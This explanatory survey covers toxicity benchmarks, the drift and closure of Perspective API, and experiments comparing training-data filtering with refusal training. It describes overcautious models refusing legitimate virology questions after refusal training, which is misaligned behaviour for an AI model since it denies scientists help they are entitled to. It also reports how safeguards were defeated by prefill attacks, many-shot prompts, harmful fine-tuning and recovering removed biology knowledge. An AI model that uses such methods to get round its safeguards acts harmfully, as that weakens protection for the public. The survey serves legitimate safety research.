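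Cohere's very low figures probably have a different cause. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, who worked at Cohere and its research laboratory, HELM counts identical continuations only once but still divides by five, so a model that writes the same toxic sentence five times gets a toxic fraction of 20% for that prompt instead of 100%.

Cohere's largest model produced at least one toxic continuation for 9.4% of the toxic prompts, but its toxic fraction was 1.9%, a fifth of that. We would expect this ratio if the five continuations for each prompt were nearly always identical and HELM counted repeated toxic continuations only once. Liang and colleagues found that Cohere's models repeated themselves this way in a separate disinformation test. If HELM had counted every copy, the model's toxic fraction would have been around 9%, similar to the other models'.

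### Image generators under one protocol

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to images. Its benchmark, HEIM, compares 26 image generators on 62 kinds of task and 12 aspects, including image quality, bias, originality and toxicity. No generator was best at everything. The researchers published the generated pictures and the human ratings, so others can rescore the same pictures.

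"Toxicity" means something different in HEIM than in HELM. *Ethical-Lens* (2024), which reused parts of HEIM, describes HEIM's toxicity scores as measures of nudity and other sexual or offensive content. An image generator that drew abusive slogans but no naked bodies might do well on a nudity score, while Perspective API, which HELM uses to measure toxicity, would rate the slogans as highly toxic.

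*Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a wider definition, which counted a picture as unsafe if it was sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. Across four models and four sets of prompts, 14.56% of the generated pictures were unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, at 18.92%. If each model produced the same number of pictures, the other three still averaged about 13.1%.

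The researchers then studied deliberate abuse of Stable Diffusion by using three editing methods to combine known hateful memes with a particular person or group. With DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of one subject, 24% of the results showed both the original meme's features and the chosen target. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model this way, so testing with prompts alone underestimates what a determined user can do with a public model.

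### Why the rates are hard to compare

Researchers have published very different failure rates for Stable Diffusion. The table below compares the results of Stöckl and of Schramowski and colleagues with those of two later studies. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) used prompts that included requests for sexual and violent pictures to compare several versions of the model, including ones that other people had altered.

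| Prompts | What counted as unsafe | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stöckl's dictionary definitions of objects | Anything the built-in sexual content filter blocked | 1.8% |
| Qu and colleagues' four sets | Five categories, from sexual to political | 18.9% |
| Schramowski and colleagues' prompts from users, related to unwanted subjects | Anything that either of two classifiers flagged | 39% |
| Prompts that included sexual and violent requests | Anything above the threshold of at least one filter | 45% to 82%, depending on the version |

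Some of this range reflects real differences between versions. In the last study, the newest model, Stable Diffusion 3, was the safest, and models from Civitai were generally less safe than those from Hugging Face. But the studies also used different prompts and definitions, which would produce a wide range even if they had all tested the same weights. The dictionary test shows how often an ordinary user might have a picture blocked, while the last study shows what happens when someone deliberately asks for unsafe images.

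Counting more kinds of content as harmful also raises the total, even if the model stays the same. Qu and colleagues might count a picture of a peaceful protest as political, but Stable Diffusion's filter was not designed to detect such pictures. A score that combines several classifiers includes all their false positives.

Tests of hosted services are also hard to interpret because they measure the model and its filters together. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with prompts likely to produce public figures, the service refused 62.8% of the prompts, and 0.7% produced a public figure. Among the prompts it answered, the rate was 0.7 / 37.2, or about 1.9%. The 0.7% rate measures how often the service fails, while the 1.9% rate is closer to how often the image generator itself produces a public figure, though it still includes the effect of rewritten prompts and an output filter.

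Researchers can test Stable Diffusion with its filter on or off, but they could test DALL·E 2 only as OpenAI offered it. A comparison of the two is therefore partly between a hosted service and a downloaded model. It can still help someone choose between them, but it cannot show whether filtering the training data caused the differences in their results.

### Old outputs, new scores

The same test can give different results on different dates if the scoring tool has changed. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with Perspective API. The number counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, a drop of 46% by these counts, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had moved the other way.

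Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in the older version to 0.11 in the newer one, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The prompts that newly counted as toxic often contained swear words inside longer words or in unusual spellings, which the older version had missed. But the changes also made new scores incomparable with old ones, and Jigsaw did not announce every update or let researchers choose an earlier version.

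Researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and scored only their own method with the current version of the scoring tool, which gave newer methods an unfair advantage. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from one steering method, published a few months before their study, its expected maximum toxicity fell from the reported 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores fell too, and once all the scores came from the same version of the tool, the steering method compared less favorably with them than its developers had reported.

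HELM had the same problem within six months of its launch, because its developers added models at different times and kept the old scores. Rescoring changed the toxic fractions of 13 of the 37 models then in the benchmark and the ranks of 24. Most changes were small. The largest was for text-curie-001, a smaller OpenAI model, whose toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' scores were so close together that this moved it from 35th place to 23rd.

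Rescoring only the outputs creates a further error, because the old scores still determine which prompts count as toxic. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's outputs, the share that were toxic after toxic prompts fell from 10.5% to 10.0%. When they also sorted the prompts by their new scores, it rose to 12.4%, because many harmless prompts were no longer classed as toxic. OPT-175B's figure likewise rose from 8.1% to 11.2%. This was still lower than GPT-3's, so the updated scores do not explain why Meta and HELM disagreed.

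Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date they were scored, and rescore older outputs before making a comparison. Developers of a benchmark that keeps adding models should also score a fixed set of texts each time, and rescore everything if those scores change.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API will be unavailable after 2026, so nobody will be able to follow this advice with it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for the closure: advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

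Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. The paper argues that the tool's closure makes an existing reproducibility problem permanent. Researchers already could not reproduce a score from an earlier version, but they could rescore old and new outputs together. Soon they will be unable to check a published score or place a new model in an old ranking. Where researchers have published the model outputs, as HELM's did, others can still score them with a different classifier, but that produces a new result instead of confirming the old one.

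The paper also questions what the scores meant in the first place. Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity only in a collection like that. If a share *t* of the texts is toxic and they otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, the odds that a text with score *s* is toxic are

*s* / (1 − *s*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

If 1% of the texts in a collection are toxic, the odds that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic are 2.33 × 0.0101, or about 0.024, which is a probability of 2.3%. This helps explain why DeepMind's raters disagreed with so many high scores once its models had become less toxic.

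Hartmann and colleagues have another objection to using one tool throughout. If a developer uses Perspective API both to filter the training data and to grade the model, the grade won't reveal the tool's mistakes. For example, if the filter wrongly removes harmless sentences about gay people, the model may score well because it avoids the subject. DeepMind's 2021 experiment used Perspective API in both roles.

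To preserve what they could, the researchers scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, between May and August 2026 and published the results. The archive contains scores and record numbers but omits the texts for privacy and licensing reasons. Developers of new classifiers can compare their scores with this fixed set. The archive cannot recover the scores of 2020 or 2022, and it has none for text from future models. The researchers recommend it only for historical comparison. For new work, they recommend human ratings where possible, or classifiers with public weights and clear version numbers.

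In the longer term, the researchers want a shared replacement that no single company controls, and they set out ten requirements for it, five of them technical. Each version should stay available for citation, and its documentation should state exactly what it measures and where it stops being reliable. It should also account for who is speaking and to whom, show how much people disagree about a text, and report its accuracy for each language separately. The language requirement responds to large gaps in Perspective API, which scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

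The other five concern control: independence from the systems under test, public weights and training data, a definition agreed with the people affected by abuse, outside audits, and funding from several sources. The paper recommends that three academic associations set up a permanent working group with its own funding, and that Jigsaw release the old models and the instructions it gave its data labellers.

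According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clearly stated scope. Detoxify, the most widely used public alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and therefore uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service, just as Jigsaw could. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma have public weights, but users define harm in the prompt, so two researchers can get different results from the same version.

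The proposal has practical problems, some of which it acknowledges. The proposed tool has not been built or tested, and the proposal gives no estimate of its cost. Recording who said what to whom would mean holding more personal data about people who are already targets of abuse. Research grants are also usually too short for a tool that needs new tests as language changes. Jigsaw's free service had spared researchers that expense for almost a decade.

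## Removing harmful material from training data or training the model to refuse, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, researchers trained sets of similar models on different data to test whether filtering the training data or training the model to refuse did more good. Comparisons of finished systems could not show this, because the systems also differed in size and purpose. The researchers hoped to settle a disagreement left over from the early systems about whether a model should never learn harmful material or has to know it to recognise and decline it. The effects of removing specialised knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, lasted fairly well. Removing abusive text made models less abusive but also worse at recognising abuse, and image generators trained without any flagged pictures still produced unsafe ones.

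### Why remove it, and why keep it

People who favour removal argue that a refusal only hides what the model can do. A model that never learned a laboratory method can't reveal it from memory, whatever the prompt. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, so attackers keep finding ways around each new safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues add that refusals and prompt filters can work, if at all, only when users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors, so they can't protect a model whose weights are public.

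*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues the opposite, using virology as an example. The facts that help a scientist develop a vaccine also help someone make a biological weapon, and the two people's questions share vocabulary and concepts. A model with no knowledge of viruses is useless to the scientist, and so is one that has only been trained to refuse, because it can't distinguish the scientist's questions from the other person's and refuses both. DeepMind's 2021 experiment had already given this view some support, because its filtered model was a worse basis for a toxicity classifier.

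### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Their data came from a version of C4 that was not filtered with the word list and from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and research papers. For the toxicity tests, they removed every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective API. They tried five thresholds, from 0.95, which left 98% of C4, to 0.3, which left 61%.

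Longpre and colleagues then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and how well it recognised toxic text. For the second test, they fine-tuned all the models on the same labelled examples. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it. Models trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, were the best at recognising it. The researchers recommend such a filter to anyone building a tool for detecting abuse.

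The strictest filter also lowered performance by an average of 2.7% across a large set of question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity, while the inverse filter raised it by 1.7%. The strict filter left the model with less training data, which may explain part of the loss. But a filter for writing quality that removed more than half of C4 still raised performance by 0.7%, so a smaller dataset doesn't always make a model worse.

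The quality filter had the side effect of making the models' output more toxic. It favoured text that resembled books, Wikipedia and a few selected websites, and books contain a lot of swearing and sex. The most toxic documents in both collections were on average better written than the least toxic ones. Selecting only for good writing, as GPT-3's developers largely did, may therefore make a model's output more toxic.

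### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people now use a base model without further adjustment. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how toxic a model would be after developers had tried to suppress its toxicity. They trained models with one billion parameters on C4 and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, raising the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that any change would come from the added posts, and they trained each mixture twice.

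They expected the extra posts to help because of how a language model represents concepts. It encodes many of them as directions in its internal values, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measured this overlap as

entanglement of concept *i* = the largest |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| for any other concept *j*

where each **v** is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with some harmless concept, suppressing one damages the other. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

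To suppress toxicity in the real models, they shifted the internal values away from the toxic direction while the models wrote. The table shows average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. The last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts* | Prediction loss |
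|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it was less toxic, at almost the same loss. Stronger steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model, so the results at those settings overstate its advantage. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model at its medium setting with the clean model at its strong setting, because their losses were similar. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

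The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the clean model scored 29.7 on *RealToxicityPrompts* and the 4chan model scored 13.0. Fine-tuning on written answers alone produced a much smaller difference, 28.0 against 25.8. With steering, toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan posts exceeded 10%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

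The models were small, and all the toxic text came from one forum. The method also makes the base model more abusive, so it is better suited to a hosted service than to a model with public weights, where anyone could switch off the steering.

### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the subjects of harmful web pages but changed how the text treated them. They trained classifiers to rate pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. For example, a page of lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and these dialogues then became essays on the ethics of the subject.

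The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave them all the same safety fine-tuning. Every model then refused almost all harmful requests. Because further training can weaken refusals, the researchers trained the models on harmless mathematics problems and tested them again.

| Training data | Attacks that succeeded after the mathematics training |
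|---|---|
| All web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a rating of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethical essays | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | 8.4% |

The warning markers are special tokens that the researchers inserted at 5% of positions in unsafe passages. As the model writes, the software can look one token ahead and discard the half of possible continuations most likely to lead to a marker. The markers had to be in the original training data for their effect to last. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics training.

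Removing every page with a rating above 0 made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Adding text helped much more than removing pages had hurt. The added text covered harmful subjects, and much of it also gave the model practice in refusing, so the experiment doesn't separate these two possible reasons for the improvement.

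O'Brien and colleagues later ran their own attacks on some of these models. Filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing many examples of harmful answers could still get past their safeguards.

The best time to introduce such material is also uncertain. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared starting after 0%, 20% and 60% of training. With ordinary generation, models were often most robust if they first trained on safe text alone and the rewritten material was added later. Starting early worked better when the software also steered the output. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which adds synthetic text designed to improve later behaviour and does not obviously need filtering.

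### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues provided the strongest evidence for removing harmful material from training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material.

The researchers' filter had two stages. First, software searched the training data for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in, which settled more than 90% of cases with little computation. A classifier then judged the rest. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught, which was 8.4% of the web text and 9.4% of the later material. Even with the classifier,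 filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public test of harmless questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version and showed no apparent loss in other subjects.

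The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

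The removed knowledge can still be recovered. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who could do that could probably afford to run it longer. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might cost more. The researchers also added false biology to the training data to confuse the model further, but this did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

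Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tasks did not fall significantly.

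The experiment also showed that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. Anthropic's most accurate classifier on synthetic documents was a large model that followed written instructions. When the researchers added it as a second check on real web pages, filtering went from reducing the trained model's dangerous knowledge to slightly increasing it. They suspect that the real pages differed too much from the synthetic documents.

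### Why knowledge differs from rudeness and nudity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what a model needs to cause each harm. A laboratory procedure depends on precise facts, which come from a small number of documents. A model trained without those documents has to guess, and a wrong guess can ruin the procedure. A model trained on ordinary English and on text about people disliking one another can put together an insult from common words, without any such facts.

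Rathi and Radford give a similar explanation for why the two kinds of filtering affect recognition differently. A model trained without medical text can still identify a medical question because the question's terms are unfamiliar. A toxic sentence mostly uses familiar words in a new way, so the model has no easy sign that the sentence is one it should refuse.

Both explanations are hypotheses, but an image-generation experiment fits them. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, a new text encoder obscured the effect of the data filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator repeatedly on about eight million pictures, varying only the share that a classifier rated unsafe. They tested each version with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe pictures.

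| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures in the output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output but left most of it. Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, almost 15% of the collection, lowered the rate of unsafe output only to 13.6%. A text encoder designed for safety lowered the rate for the model trained without flagged pictures from 16.6% to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the generator's ability to combine what it has learned. A model can learn about bodies, blood and weapons from individually harmless pictures.

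The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. A model trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures produced unsafe output 20.6% of the time when they were mixed into eight million pictures, and 26.2% when they were mixed into one million. With ordinary prompts, every version produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, so filtering did little for users who asked for nothing harmful. It made deliberate misuse somewhat harder without measurably reducing image quality.

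### Where filtering fails

Filtering harmful material out of training data doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered them well when the prompt included the abstract, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

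The practical danger depends on how easy the information is to find, because a person could read anything a search engine returns without the model's help. A company that runs its own service can make use of the gap in the model's knowledge by connecting the model to a specialist database only for users it trusts.

A model may also work out harmful answers from harmless data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the 4chan experiment) demonstrated this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. A statement that a drug causes heart failure is a useful warning, but it is dangerous to answer someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure. The researchers removed all such answers from the training data and trained a small model on the rest.

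The model learned to reverse the warnings. After safety fine-tuning it refused direct requests, but attackers who wrote the start of its answer got a harmful reply 30.6% of the time. After harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 43.2%. Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Every effect in this world was either safe or unsafe, which is far simpler than real medicine, but the same problem could arise wherever a warning contains the information needed to cause the harm.

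For their own solution, the researchers inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each passage of the training text and taught the model to stop after an "Unsafe". The rates fell to 7.6% and 2.2%, with no loss of accuracy. They then used the method on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on real web text. It resisted attacks better than both a conventionally trained model and the model from *Safety Pretraining*.

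How long a gap lasts also depends on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web collection and trained models with up to about a billion parameters on the rest. The largest needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a short novel, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting the next word of a medical article is partly a matter of style, whereas the test in the biology experiment required particular facts. This may help explain why the result looks much weaker than the biology experiment's resistance to 305 million tokens.

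To strengthen the filter, Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but that is still very little text for a determined attacker to collect. The model's general predictions barely suffered, although it became somewhat worse at biology.

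### Filtering and refusal in the same model

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole medical documents, and another replaced only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder.

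The finer filter removed more medical ability while reducing ability in related subjects less. For the largest models, an unfiltered model could match the medical predictions of the finely filtered one with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Matching a model trained with the filter that removed whole documents took about 1/30.

The researchers then trained these models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with the finer filter refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. So if developers filter a subject out of the training data, the model can still learn to refuse questions about it, but success depends on how they filter it.

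The filtered models could separate medicine from everything else, but they were worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. This matters for a service that should answer most questions in a field and refuse a few. Lee and colleagues studied this case and concluded that the model should learn the dangerous answers. They put a special marker, which users of the finished service never see, before hazardous sentences in the training text. During fine-tuning, the model learned to give the dangerous answer when the marker was present and to refuse the same question when it was absent.

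In a test on a model with 14 billion parameters, the marker method and ordinary refusal training both made the model refuse most hazardous biology questions. But after ordinary refusal training, the model also refused 97 of 166 questions from a general virology test, compared with 33 after the marker method. Its average score on general knowledge and biology fell from 79.7% to 47.9% with ordinary refusal training and to 74.2% with the marker method.

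The researchers also varied the share of the dangerous answers they taught that were correct, from 30% to 100%. The more hazardous knowledge a model retained, the better it distinguished questions to refuse from questions to answer. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs), but the researchers had assigned the shares at random, so it is good evidence that the knowledge itself helped.

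Lee and colleagues compared their method with refusal training and with attempts to erase knowledge afterwards, but not with a model trained on filtered data. They also assumed that the weights would stay private, since anyone who had them could supply the marker and get the dangerous answers. Their result therefore supports keeping the knowledge in a hosted service that has to help virologists, but not in a model that anyone can download.

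### What developers do

Most leading developers now do some of both. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers, including Anthropic, mentioned filtering for harmful content. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has removed material about dangerous biology or mainly pornography.

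The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a new language model whose developers combined data filtering with safety training. They removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and sensitive personal information from the training data. They then trained two separate versions of the base model, one for general ability and one for safety, and taught the final model to combine what the two had learned. The developers plan to add filters for individual harms, which suggests that their current filters are fairly general.

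Image generators with public weights have become less safe by at least one measure. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 of these models, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Newer models may follow harmful prompts more accurately, or their developers may filter less. The researchers could not determine the cause because the training data for many of the models is secret.
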